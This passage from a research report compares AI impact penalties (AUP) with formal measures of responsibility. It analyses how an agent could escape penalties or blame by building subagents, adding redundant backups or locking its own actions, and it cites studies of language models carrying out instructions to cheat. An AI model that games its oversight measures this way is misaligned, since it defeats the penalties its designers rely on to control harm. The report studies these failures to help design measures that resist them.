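| Triantafyllou and colleagues, m/k | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues, corrected | 1 | 1/2 |

Chockler and Halpern's original definition gives the best result here because it counts only variables that change. The backup did not act, so holding it inactive changes nothing, N is 0 and the degree is 1. The definition that Alechina and colleagues use also counts variables held fixed, so the degree falls to 1/2. But the original definition has the same weakness as in Suzy's case. If the modeller rules out the possibility that the backup fails to step in, the act has degree 1/2 only when the model has a variable for whether the backup was switched on. Without that variable, no contingency is left and the degree is 0.

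Counting the builder's earlier decision to set up the standby brings the corrected share back to 1. Setting up the standby and acting were both the builder's own actions, and the harm would not have happened if it had done neither.

The full formula of Triantafyllou and colleagues, however, uses a weighted average of the ratios for all the causes rather than the highest ratio, because an agent that is part of many causes had more power over the outcome. Averaging creates another way to reduce an agent's share. Suppose a builder makes a subagent, which instructs a second subagent, and so on through n subagents, the last of which does the harm. Each step was necessary, so each is a cause by itself. The builder's ratio is 1 for its own step and 0 for the n others. With equal weights, its share is 1/(n+1), so nine subagents reduce it to 1/10. (This is again a calculation from their definition,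 not a case they discuss.) A designer could prevent this by putting all the weight on the cause with the highest ratio, which the formula allows.

### Shares that add up

Other measures come from game theory. Mu and Najib use the Shapley value, which is the average of what an agent adds when it joins a group, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. An agent adds to the group by making the harm more likely, assuming that everyone outside the group tries to prevent it.

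In the paper's example, two cars approach a crossing in the snow and neither brakes, so they crash. If both had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so the probability of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The cars therefore share a responsibility of 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The first car's share is the average of what its failure to brake adds to the probability of a crash when the second car brakes, 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48, and when it doesn't, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This average is 0.64, which leaves 0.24 for the second car. The first car's share is larger because it had a better chance of stopping.

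Redundancy lowers each agent's degree of responsibility even when the total is fixed. If k+1 agents each do something sufficient for a harm, and each could have refrained, they divide a total of 1 equally, so each has a degree of 1/(k+1).

In an earlier paper, *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compared measures that divide blame for a team's lost reward. They wanted a measure to be performance-incentivizing, meaning that an agent should not receive more blame after switching to a policy that gives the team a better result, if the other agents' policies stay the same. The Shapley value does not meet this requirement, and neither does the Banzhaf index, a similar average with different weights.

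They proved that no measure can meet this condition while also distributing exactly the lost reward, treating equal contributors equally, and giving no blame to agents who contributed nothing to the loss. Their proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The reward is 0.9 if either chooses 1. Otherwise it is 2 if either chooses 2, and 0 if both choose 0.

If both agents choose 0, they lose 2, and each gets blame of 1 because their positions are identical. If the first agent then switches to 1, the reward rises to 0.9 and the loss shrinks to 1.1. The second agent can no longer improve the reward by changing its choice, and the first could recover the whole loss alone, so the first gets all the blame. Improving the outcome has therefore raised the first agent's blame from 1 to 1.1.

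They also ran a test in a gridworld where one agent steers and another can override it at a cost. The overriding agent plans using a model of how the first agent behaves. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, the overriding agent did not get the least blame when its model was accurate, so both measures gave it a reason to act on false beliefs.

Two other measures passed this test, but neither would stop redundancy gaming. Marginal contribution, which is performance-incentivizing, assigns an agent blame for what it could have gained for the team by changing only its own policy. Average participation, which the three researchers devised, meets a weaker version of the condition and spreads the blame for each group's loss over the members who matter. In another of their experiments, with four agents, marginal contribution assigned no blame once an improvement required two agents to change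 together.

Applying the formulas to a harm of 1 that any one of several agents is enough to cause gives the following shares for each agent. (The figures do not appear in the papers.)

| Measure | No backup | One backup | Nine backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Banzhaf index | 1 | 1/2 | 1/512 |
| Average participation | 1 | 1/6 | 1/10,230 |
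| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The only fully performance-incentivizing measure in the table is also the easiest to game, since one backup removes the penalty altogether. The performance-incentivizing condition holds the other agents' policies fixed, but an agent that games the measure through redundancy changes what other agents do. Triantafyllou and colleagues warned in 2021 that measures which assign too little blame can encourage bad behaviour.

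Under Mu and Najib's definition, as with degrees of responsibility, an agent's share depends on whether the model includes the creation of the subagents. Suppose a builder makes k subagents and leaves them to cause the harm, and each could refuse. The harm requires the builder and at least one subagent, so the builder's share is k/(k+1). This is 1/2 with one subagent and 9/10 with nine, so adding subagents increases the share here. If the subagents are hard-wired and cannot refuse, the builder's share is 1. But if the model starts after the hard-wired subagents exist, nobody in it can prevent the harm, and every share is 0.

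## Responsibility for outcomes brought about through others

The measures so far assign shares of responsibility to acts and agents that the model already lists. Philosophers and lawyers also disagree about the more basic question of whether someone who gets another person to do harm is responsible for it at all.

### A gun and a go-between

*How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) compares two killings. In "Lone Killer", Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots at him, knowing that this will kill him with probability 0.8. In "Testimony", Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of Omar, a vengeful robber who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer gives Omar no order and makes no deal with him, but tells him the truth in order to get Mouzone killed, again with probability 0.8. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides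 to kill Mouzone and does so.

Blomberg argues that Stringer is equally to blame in Lone Killer and Testimony. People directly control only their basic actions, such as flexing a finger or moving their lips. They become responsible for a result if their action caused it and they intended and foresaw that it would do so in roughly that way. This is why Stringer is responsible for the death in Lone Killer, and Testimony meets the same conditions.

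Omar is also fully to blame. Blomberg denies that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide among the guilty. The Shapley value divides a fixed total, so a measure that followed Blomberg would have to give up that property. The argument assumes that people can be responsible for results as well as for what they directly control.

### The case for the intervening agent

Anglo-American law generally treats Omar's choice as breaking the link between Stringer and the death. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré on this principle. A second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, as long as the two are not acting in concert and the second intends the harm or recklessly risks it.

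On this principle, Stringer is not legally liable in Testimony. But if he had framed an innocent Mouzone with fabricated evidence, an American court could convict him of instigating murder. Blomberg sees no moral difference between the two cases, since Stringer can predict the effect of the truth as well as the effect of the lie. The legal rule may still be sensible, because courts rarely know what somebody foresaw.

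Probability may explain part of the intuition behind the rule. Suppose lending a car to a friend raises the chance of an illegal race by 50 percentage points, and the race carries a 20% risk of injuring somebody. The lender has then added only a 10% risk of injury. Bazargan-Forward accepts this as a partial explanation, but it gives no reason to reduce Stringer's responsibility, because harm is equally likely whether he uses Omar or the gun.

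In Bazargan-Forward's own argument, the second person commits an additional wrong, but this does not reduce the first person's wrong. If an employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer and a vandal takes it, the vandal wrongs the employee too, by making the employee liable for damage the employee never wanted. A builder could hardly make this complaint about a subagent that does what the builder designed it to do.

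Other philosophers object that Stringer has too little control over Omar. A gun works reliably in many circumstances, but Omar might give up if he saw a police car. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that only the most robust earlier cause of a result is responsible for it, and that cause would usually be Omar's own intention. Blomberg answers with Alfred Mele's story of Diana, a supremely intelligent being who assembles a zygote so that the person it becomes will decide, thirty years later, to do what she wants. A small change in the background could have ruined her plan, but Diana knew there would be none, so Blomberg holds her responsible.

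Diana closely resembles the builder in the teleporter corridor, which also knows exactly what its creation will do. Even Hart and Honoré's principle would probably not excuse that builder, because it and the subagent act in concert. Blomberg (2024) discusses Bazargan-Forward's account of authority in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability*. On that account, a person who does the deliberating can be accountable for the wrongful purpose of an act that someone else carries out.

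Blomberg's argument is mainly about intended harm, so it is harder to apply to side effects. Blomberg also thinks that someone who recklessly brings about another's wrongdoing is not fully to blame. A measure based on intention would therefore penalize an agent too little for side effects, which it usually doesn't intend.

Formal work on causation also counts actions before the final one as causes. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance give the example of one prison guard who loads a gun and another who shoots an inmate with it. They count an action as a cause if it made a later cause possible, so both the loading and the shooting are causes. Doing nothing is never a cause in this sense. A builder who makes a subagent and then stands by is therefore causally responsible for making it,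 but not for standing by. They use a separate notion, strategic responsibility, for people who could have prevented an outcome and did not.

### When nobody could have prevented it

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) starts from that second notion. An agent is responsible for a broken rule if it had a strategy that would have guaranteed the rule was kept, whatever the other agents did. The paper illustrates this with factories on a river, where 15 kg of pollutant kills the fish.

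Suppose 20 kg of waste kills the fish but 10 kg does not. If factory A dumps 20 kg and factory B dumps 10 kg, only A is responsible, because only A could have saved the fish by not dumping. If each dumps 10 kg, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish.

If each factory has 20 kg instead, either can kill the fish alone. When they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, so if one or both dump, the fish die and nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov call the set of such outcomes a responsibility gap. If 1 means dumping and 0 means holding back, with A's choice first, the gap is {(1,0), (0,1), (1,1)}.

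The gap shrinks if the factories decide in turn, with B seeing A's choice before making its own. If A holds back and B dumps, B is now responsible, because it knew it could save the fish. The outcomes (1,0) and (1,1) stay in the gap, because A could not have guaranteed the fish's survival and B could not save them once A had dumped.

But A could have prevented the gap by holding back, because then either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for their death. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the death, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. They compare A to the chair of a conference committee who assigns nobody to review a paper, and so is responsible for there being no reviewer to blame.

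With a third factory, C, also holding 20 kg and choosing last, the same reasoning goes one level further:

| Who dumps | Who is responsible | Order of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Only C | C | First |
| B, with or without C, but not A | B | Second |
| A, with or without the others | A | Third |

If A dumps, no factory could have guaranteed an outcome without a first-order gap. If A had held back, B might still have dumped, and nobody would have been responsible at the first order. But B would then have been responsible at the second order, so A could have avoided the second-order gap by holding back.

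In general, the gap of order d contains every outcome in which the rule is broken and nobody is responsible at any order up to d. An agent has responsibility of order d+1 for an outcome in that gap if, given the choices already made, the agent could have guaranteed an outcome outside the gap.

### What the two theorems mean

Jiang and Naumov prove that with n agents, the gap of order n is always empty, meaning that whenever the rule is broken, somebody is responsible at some order from 1 to n. They assume that each agent moves once, in a fixed sequence, and that at least one combination of choices would keep the rule.

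The proof works backwards from such a combination. If only the last agent departs from the combination and the rule is broken, that agent has first-order responsibility because it could have kept the rule. Now suppose the last two agents depart from the combination. If the second-to-last agent had followed it, either the rule would have been kept or the last agent would have been responsible. The second-to-last agent therefore has at most second-order responsibility, unless some agent already has first-order responsibility. Repeating this step back to the first agent covers every case.

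Sometimes fewer orders are enough. If the three factories hold 20, 10 and 10 kg and choose in that order, the second-order gap is already empty. By the second theorem, deciding in general whether responsibility up to order d leaves no gap is Π_(2d+1)-complete.

For d = 1, the question is whether, for every outcome that breaks the rule, there is an agent with a choice that would have kept the rule for every possible later choice. This question has three alternating layers of "for every" and "there is", and each further order adds two more. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any with that many layers. Some problems with only one layer have no known fast method that always works, and complexity theorists expect each extra layer to make problems harder.

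This means that a designer probably can't certify large systems with one efficient, general-purpose test, though it doesn't make it hard to find who is responsible in a small case like the factories. Qi Shi had shown that such checks take a manageable time relative to the size of the full tree of possible choices, but the tree doubles with every yes-or-no choice, so thirty choices give over a billion endings.

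### A builder that moves first

Jiang and Naumov's definition can be applied to an agent that makes others, though they do not discuss this case. Suppose a builder first decides whether to make k subagents. Each subagent then decides whether to cause a harm that any one of them can cause alone. If the builder makes none, there is no harm, whatever anyone else chooses. The builder therefore has first-order responsibility whenever the harm happens, regardless of how many subagents it made.

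This remains true if the builder also performs the harmful act itself as part of its first move. It could have avoided both building and acting, so the harm was preventable. But under the 1/(N+1) measure, separate acts of building can dilute the builder's responsibility for the harmful act it performs itself.

Redundancy matters again if agents outside the builder's control could cause the same harm later. With one such outsider, the builder can no longer guarantee that the harm won't happen, so its responsibility is only second-order. With ten outsiders acting in turn, it is eleventh-order. A designer who penalised only first-order responsibility would not penalise the builder if there were even one outsider. If the penalty were 10 divided by the order, ten outsiders would reduce it to 0.91, the same as with ten backups under the 1/(N+1) measure. A flat penalty for responsibility of any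 order would stay the same however many outsiders there were.

Jiang and Naumov use redundancy in much the same way to prove the second theorem. They construct a case where a rule can be broken in any one of d+1 ways, and where changing one agent's choice removes at most one of them. If all d+1 happen, nobody is responsible at order d or below.

Even under a flat penalty, once factory A has dumped, B can dump too without being responsible at any order, because the fish will die whatever B does. A builder could exploit this by letting its subagent act first, if the model leaves out the decision to build the subagent.

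Real software agents also tend to act more than once. Shi's earlier result covers this case, but it guarantees an empty gap only at a much higher order. For ten agents with one yes-or-no choice each, Shi's result gives order 1,023, compared with order 10 from Jiang and Naumov's theorem.

### Blaming the group

The main alternative is to hold a group responsible. Suppose A holds back in the three-factory case, and B and C both dump. No single factory could have guaranteed the fish's survival, but B and C could have done so by agreeing to hold back. Under the usual rule, the responsible group is the minimal one that could have prevented the outcome, meaning that it could not have done so without every member. Here that group is B and C.

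Jiang and Naumov object that this spreads responsibility between the members and can create a "circle of blame", in which each blames the other. Under higher-order responsibility, only B is responsible. That is clearer, but B is responsible only because it chose before C. If they had polluted the river in the opposite order, C would be responsible instead, for the same amount of pollutant.

When assigning blame, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019, *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*) consider how hard it would have been for the group to act together. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too. An earlier definition by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner assigns each fisherman almost no blame, because none of them thought he could make a difference.

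Friedenberg and Halpern apply a similar formula to the whole group. They compare the probability of the bad outcome with what it would have been if the group had coordinated, and reduce the blame according to the cost:

group blame = (fall in probability) × (N − extra cost) / N,

where N sets how much cost matters. They use whichever form of coordination gives the highest result. If the fishermen share no language, coordination is very costly and the group's blame is close to 0. If they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, it may be close to 1.

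They then divide the blame using the Shapley value. They show that only this division satisfies three conditions: the shares add up to the group's blame, an agent's share doesn't depend on its name, and an agent's share never falls when its contribution to every group's blame rises. If the 100 fishermen are in identical positions and the group's blame is 1, each gets 0.01. This is better than 0, but it would hardly deter a fisherman who stood to gain much from overfishing.

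A second example shows how much a share depends on beliefs. A committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass, but five members vote no. Friedenberg and Halpern calculate the blame from the viewpoint of different members:

| The member's beliefs and vote | Group's blame | Member's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Votes no; thinks each colleague is 60% likely to vote yes | 0.390 | 0.073 |
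| The same, but changing its own vote would cost less | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| The same as the first, but thinks social pressure works less well | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| The same as the first, but thinks each colleague is only 40% likely to vote yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| The same as the first, but votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The group has less blame in the third row than in the first, but the member has slightly more, because its own vote matters more when pressure is less effective.

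An agent under a penalty could exploit the fact that a group is less to blame when its members find it harder to coordinate. It could do this by making subagents that cannot communicate. Counting the agent's choice to make them would restore the blame, since the agent could easily have prevented the harm by not making them. However, Friedenberg and Halpern's definition allows only one action per agent, so it does not cover an agent that makes subagents and then acts again.

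### Gaps, fragments and dictators

A designer can change how agents make decisions together instead of choosing a better measure. Naumov (2026), in *Responsible Mechanism Design*, proposes this as a field of research. He holds an agent responsible if it could have prevented the outcome or if its action made the outcome unavoidable.

With the addition, if two factories have 20 kg each, any factory that dumps is responsible, even if they choose at the same time, because dumping 20 kg guarantees that the fish will die. Redundancy therefore no longer removes responsibility when each cause is sufficient by itself. But suppose three subagents dump 10 kg each at the same time. No single subagent's 10 kg is enough to kill the fish, and none could have saved them by holding back, because the other two would still have dumped a lethal 20 kg. All three escape responsibility. If they act in turn, the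 second is responsible, because its 10 kg guarantees that the fish will die.

Naumov also considers a driver who hands control of a car to an autopilot, which hands it back before the car kills a pedestrian. Both could have stopped the car, so both are responsible, and handing over control did not remove the driver's responsibility. Only the driver, who had the last chance to brake, made the death unavoidable.

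Closing every gap in responsibility can have a drawback, which Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees studied in 2018 for procedures where several people judge a candidate on several criteria. Three judges might each want to reject a candidate for failing a different criterion. Two of the three then think the candidate passes each criterion, so a majority vote on each one accepts a candidate whom every judge would reject. One judge can rarely guarantee a different result, so Braham and van Hees ask whether each judge took the action most likely to prevent it.

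Jiang and Naumov report a proof that if such a procedure has neither a responsibility gap nor fragmentation, it is a dictatorship, where one person determines the group's decision. Fragmentation means that different people are responsible for different aspects of an outcome. In Naumov's example, a professor is hiring a researcher in AI ethics. An assistant draws up a shortlist of people with no background in ethics, and the professor picks one who has no background in AI either. The assistant is responsible for the new researcher's lack of background in ethics, and the professor for the lack of background in AI.

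A builder that can either cause a harm or prevent it is a dictator in Naumov's sense, because it can guarantee either outcome from the start, so there is no responsibility gap. The theorem is more of a problem for designers who want independent agents with different owners to decide together, since they may have to accept a gap, fragmentation or a dictator.

### Counting causes that make no difference

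*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) directly addresses overdetermination. Beckers defines an agent as responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and it believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. For causation, Beckers uses a version of the idea that a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. If two assassins' bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment, each shot is sufficient by itself, so each is a cause.

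Beckers then compares two ways to define the condition on beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask whether the agent failed to minimise the probability of the outcome. If ten members of a firing squad are each certain that the others will shoot, none of them can affect that probability, so none is responsible. Beckers finds this unacceptable. Braham and van Hees ask whether the agent failed to minimise the probability of causing the outcome. This works for the firing squad, but Beckers describes a bomb with two switches and three detonators. A man can make the explosion certain while minimising the probability that his own act causes it, and so avoid responsibility under this definition.

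Beckers therefore gives the probability of the outcome priority over the probability of causing it. An agent is responsible if it could have made the outcome less likely, or if it could have made itself less likely to be a cause without making the outcome more likely. Each member of the firing squad could have done the second by not shooting.

The degree of responsibility is a weighted sum of how much the agent raised the probability of the outcome and how much it raised the probability of causing that outcome. With equal weights of one half, an assassin acting alone has degree 1. If others are certain to shoot too, the assassin doesn't affect the probability of death but still raises the probability of causing it from 0 to 1, so the degree is 1/2, however many others there are. (The weights and figures are an illustration, not an example from Beckers.) Under the earlier penalty of 10 times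 the degree of responsibility, backups would never reduce the penalty below 5, so it would always outweigh a gain of 1 from the harm.

This is a much better defence against redundancy gaming than 1/(N+1). But the agent could also leave the harmful act to a backup that is certain to carry it out. Because the agent held back, it would not cause the harm, and it would be responsible only for setting up the backup.

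### How people judge and use go-betweens

Experiments suggest that people's judgments of responsibility also depend on what others are likely to do. Beckers cites a 2021 study by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado in which participants held someone who acted typically more responsible than someone who acted atypically when either person's action was enough for the outcome. When the outcome needed both actions, they held the person who acted atypically more responsible. Beckers's measure gives similar results. If a reliable assassin and a hesitant one both shoot, the reliable one had little reason to expect the other's shot, so he had more reason to think that the death depended on his own. By the same logic, an agent with reliable backups would seem less responsible.

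Experiments by Guy Grinfeld and colleagues also suggest that people judge an agent as more causally responsible when its action would have led to the result in a wider range of circumstances. This might support holding an agent less responsible when it acts through somebody as unpredictable as Omar. But Blomberg points out that the experiments did not separate the effect of this range from the effect of how well the agent could foresee the result.

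Delegating to a machine may reduce blame more than delegating to a person does. In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily when they had delegated to a machine.

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) report 13 studies with over 8,000 participants, mainly using a task where people earn more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12–16% were when they delegated the reporting to a machine by setting its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. Language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out instructions to cheat fully. Explicitly prohibiting cheating in the task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

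These results concern people who delegate, not AI agents that build subagents. The participants may have cheated more because they could avoid spelling out a dishonest instruction, and that might not matter to an agent that only maximises a reward. The models' compliance is more relevant, because it suggests that a go-between made from such a model would often carry out a dishonest instruction.

There is less evidence about responsibility among AI agents that interact with each other. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The paper reports these failures as case studies and leaves open who is accountable for the resulting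 harm.

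## Whether the two failures have one cause

A subagent lets its builder escape an AUP penalty, and backups let an agent shrink its share of responsibility. In both cases the agent prepares something in advance and then incurs a smaller penalty. There are at least three ways to explain the resemblance:

- The single-agent claim: the measure refers to one agent, so it misses effects that pass through another.
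- The comparison claim: the measure compares the world with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise, and the agent can alter that counterfactual beforehand.
- The proxy claim: any measure stops tracking what it stood for once an agent optimises against it.

Armstrong and Turner each explained how an agent can use a subagent to escape the AUP penalty, and Triantafyllou and colleagues noticed that an agent can manipulate its own degree of responsibility, but none of them compares the two failures. Most of the cases below come from their work. This report adds the tests, the table of results and the differences at the end.

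### The robot that stops itself from turning

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a robot that locks its legs to walk straight ahead can take the short corridor past the red button without a penalty, even though there is no second agent.

With a penalty on gains only and a discount factor of 0.95, the plan is worth 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599 if fitting the lock takes one turn, compared with 0.377 for building a subagent in ten turns and 0.238 for walking the long way round. The robot must be unable to undo the lock, because otherwise its best plan for reaching the red button would start with undoing it. If the penalty covers losses too, the robot needs a lock that always leaves the red button exactly eight turns away.

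Armstrong later worked out an example for the stepwise baseline. A robot starts 7 moves from a red button, which is the auxiliary goal, and has to reach a blue one. The short route takes 8 moves and comes within 3 moves of the red button. The long route takes 46 moves and goes as far as 30 moves from it. The red button lies to the south, and the robot can block itself from moving south for a set number of turns without using a turn to do so.

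Armstrong leaves the numbers open. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 2 for the blue button, an auxiliary reward of 1 and a block of 40 turns, the plans compare as follows (the penalties are not discounted):

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk the short route | 0.861 | 0.501 | 0.360 |
| Walk the long route | 0.016 | 0.872 | −0.856 |
| Block southward moves, then walk the short route | 0.861 | 0.468 | 0.393 |

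The block carries a one-time penalty because it delays any trip to the red button. Walking then adds no further penalty, because wherever the robot stands in the corridor, its quickest way to the red button is to wait above it until the block lifts and then take three steps south. Armstrong wrote that the block is better than both walks, but this is false when the discount factor is above about 0.905. The one-time penalty is then larger than the penalties on the short route, so the robot does better without the block.

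Armstrong compared such tricks to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast. Odysseus wanted to stop himself from doing something he knew he would try to do. But the robot has no wish to go south, so it gives up only an action it would never have taken.

### Why the number of agents is not the cause

The single-agent claim cannot explain this robot, because the robot still does all the walking itself. A defender could call the blocked robot in effect a new agent, built by the old one. But if every change in an agent produced a new agent, the claim would no longer be about effects that pass through others.

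Responsibility measures can also fail without a second agent. In the example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, the assassin's own plan to poison the water later if necessary halved the assassin's share of responsibility, as measured by the ratio m/k.

The "twenty billion questions" measure, used with a stepwise baseline, is a third counterexample. It has no term for any agent's abilities, yet an agent can escape the penalty by building a subagent and then doing nothing. The subagent isn't necessary, because a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses every delayed effect, as a commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* pointed out.

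A reference to one particular agent is not enough to cause the failure, even if the claim is widened to cover the baseline. The stepwise baseline does refer to one agent, since it is what would have happened if that agent had done nothing. But the inaction baseline does too, and subagents do not undermine twenty billion questions when it uses that baseline.

The claim is partly right. AUP leaves out the subagent's abilities. Similarly, when a builder and its k backups each have a share of 1/(k+1), the shares add up to 1, but the builder is penalized only for its own share.

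Even so, the two measures treat other agents in opposite ways. AUP does not count what a subagent can do, so an agent can reduce its penalty by building one. Adding backups lowers an agent's degree of responsibility because that measure counts what the backups did or would have done. If it depended only on whether the agent had done something sufficient for the harm, adding backups would not lower it.

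### What would have happened otherwise

The comparison claim does better, but applying it to AUP requires some care because AUP contains two counterfactuals. The first is what the world would be like if the agent had done nothing. The second is how much of the auxiliary reward the agent would get if it switched to pursuing that reward from now on.

Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that builds a subagent changes what would happen if the agent then did nothing, because the subagent would still run. The inaction baseline prevents this.

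An agent can still manipulate the change of goal under either baseline. The robot that locks its legs changes what it would get if it went after the red button. A builder does much the same when it makes a subagent that will not respond to the builder's change of goal. In Armstrong's extreme case, the builder is boxed inside its own subagent, which is the original agent with fewer restrictions.

Armstrong's own explanation, that an agent can evade the penalty by restricting its future actions, concerns this second counterfactual. He considered the subagent a particularly clear example because it allows very fine control over the restrictions.

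*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* concludes that the agent's reason to limit its own later choices comes from the calculation of the best policy for each auxiliary reward, not from the baseline, which resets at every step. A penalty that depends only on the environment, the current state and the previous state is an ordinary reward function, and an agent that maximises an ordinary reward has no reason to limit its later choices. The AUP penalty also depends on which actions are available to the agent, so the agent can change the penalty by restricting its own actions.

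Armstrong added the caveat that "the robot cannot go south" can mean either that the robot has one fewer action or that it is in a state where going south has no effect. Under the second description, the set of actions never changes and the robot is formally consistent. But it still has the same reason to put itself in that state, so rewriting the model this way does not remove the problem.

A commenter on that post doubted that an agent could restrict itself with an action that the model of its environment leaves out, such as breaking its own legs. That would be a separate error in the model. The commenter also thought that the trick depends on what calculates the penalty. If the calculation happens outside the agent, the agent has to signal that its options have changed. But if its signals can change the calculation, it could simply announce that it will never do anything with more than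 the minimum penalty. This limits the escape, because a robot with locked legs gains nothing if the designer's calculation still counts turning among its options.

Armstrong's diagnosis also explains why a limit on losses still works. Attainable utility is the maximum over all the policies the agent could follow, so removing policies can lower it but never raise it. An agent can therefore restrict itself to reduce a penalty for gaining ability, but doing so would increase a penalty for losing ability. Armstrong had not expected this half of AUP to hold up, and counted it in the method's favour.

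But his diagnosis does not cover every case. Twenty billion questions involves no maximum over policies, yet it still fails with a stepwise baseline, and an agent that adds a backup does not restrict its own actions. The comparison claim is broader and covers both cases, because an agent that builds a subagent has changed what happens when it does nothing, and an agent that adds backups has changed what would have happened without its act.

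The assassin is the closest parallel to the robot with locked legs. Each commits in advance to how it would act in a situation that never arises, and the measure evaluates that situation. But the robot commits to doing less, while the assassin commits to doing more.

The comparison claim also has a weakness, because it can be interpreted loosely. In the two-button world with an inaction baseline, the builder never moves and its attainable utility never changes. Saying that it altered a counterfactual has to mean that it kept its attainable utility from rising by making a subagent that ignores orders. That reading seems fair, since an obedient subagent would have raised the builder's attainable utility to 0.95, but it is less natural than the reading for the stepwise baseline.

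### When a measure stops tracking power

Turner's diagnosis of the teleporter corridor is closer to the proxy claim. He thought the important point was that the agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking the power it can actually exert over the world. Armstrong later said similarly that the formula and the intuitive idea of power match in typical environments but differ in extreme ones, so a designer needs an AI that can extend the idea, rather than the formula, to the extreme ones.

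AUP has always relied on a correlation. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP, the insight is that actions with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably have large effects on the true goal too. This correlation may hold well for ordinary actions but fail for a plan that an agent selects because it barely affects the auxiliary goals.

The same is true of degrees of responsibility. In ordinary cases, an agent whose act was one of several sufficient causes often made less difference than one that acted alone. This pattern doesn't hold when the agent installs the other causes itself.

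The proxy claim is true of both failures, but it is equally true of measures that did not fail. Twenty billion questions and a penalty on lost abilities are both proxies for harm, yet a subagent defeats neither when they use the inaction baseline. The corrected measure of Triantafyllou and colleagues is also a proxy, and it still assigns the assassin a share of 1. Someone who knew only that optimisation spoils measures could not have said which of these would survive, or which kind of plan to test them against.

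It would be unfair to blame Turner for this, because he expected that designers could define an agent's own power cleanly enough to resist manipulation. He compared the subagent problem to the easier kind of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward signal because of a poor design choice rather than because human values are hard to specify. On that view, designers should look for the faulty choice, and the comparison claim indicates where to look.

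Armstrong's version also differs from the proxy claim in that a measure can fail when circumstances change, even if no agent is optimising against it. One of his examples of concepts that stop occurring together is a program that was meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. It instead learned to detect chest drains, which are a treatment for the condition, even though nothing was trying to deceive anybody.

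### The cases side by side

The table shows which claims explain the smaller penalty in each case. "In hindsight" means the claim fits the result but gave no reason to expect it from this measure in particular.

| Case | Single-agent claim | Comparison claim | Proxy claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subagent under AUP | Partly | Yes | In hindsight |
| A robot that stops itself from turning, under AUP | No | Yes | In hindsight |
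| A subagent under twenty billion questions with a stepwise baseline | No | Yes | In hindsight |
| Backups that are other agents | Partly | Yes | In hindsight |
| Backups that are the agent's own later acts | No | Yes | In hindsight |
| A natural backup that nobody arranged | No | No | No |

A backup can be natural, such as lightning that would have burned the forest without the arsonist's match. Chockler and Halpern's definition gives the match a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though the arsonist did not send the lightning, no other agent is involved, and nobody has optimised anything. The reduction comes from the definition itself, which gives an act a smaller share when something else was also sufficient.

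The drop is even larger under Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition, because it allows only agents' actions as causes and contingencies. If the lightning is certain to strike, no change in anyone's actions would save the forest, so no action is a cause and the arsonist's degree of responsibility is 0.

A discount of this kind does little harm when the backup is a natural event. If lightning has an even chance of striking and the arsonist drops the match regardless, the match raises the probability of a fire from 0.5 to 1. The arsonist's expected degree of responsibility is 0.75 by Chockler and Halpern's definition and 0.5 by the other definition, so it is at least as large as the added risk of 0.5. By contrast, an agent that builds nine backups and then acts alongside them raises the probability of harm from 0 to 1, but its share of responsibility is 1/10 if the model leaves out the construction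 of the backups.

AUP makes a similar allowance. If a landslide blocks the alcoves in the teleporter corridor, the robot's attainable utility falls to zero, but an idle robot isn't penalized because the landslide would have happened anyway. Designers want the baseline to work this way, but the allowance becomes a loophole when the agent itself causes what would have happened anyway.

Each measure allows for what would have happened without the agent's latest act, or for what the agent would do in some other situation, without checking whether the agent arranged it. This is the closest the two failures come to having one cause. It explains the gaming in the first five rows, but not why a share of responsibility should fall in the sixth. That is a decision about how to divide responsibility, and it would need defending even if no agent ever exploited it.

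### Turner's objection to talk of responsibility

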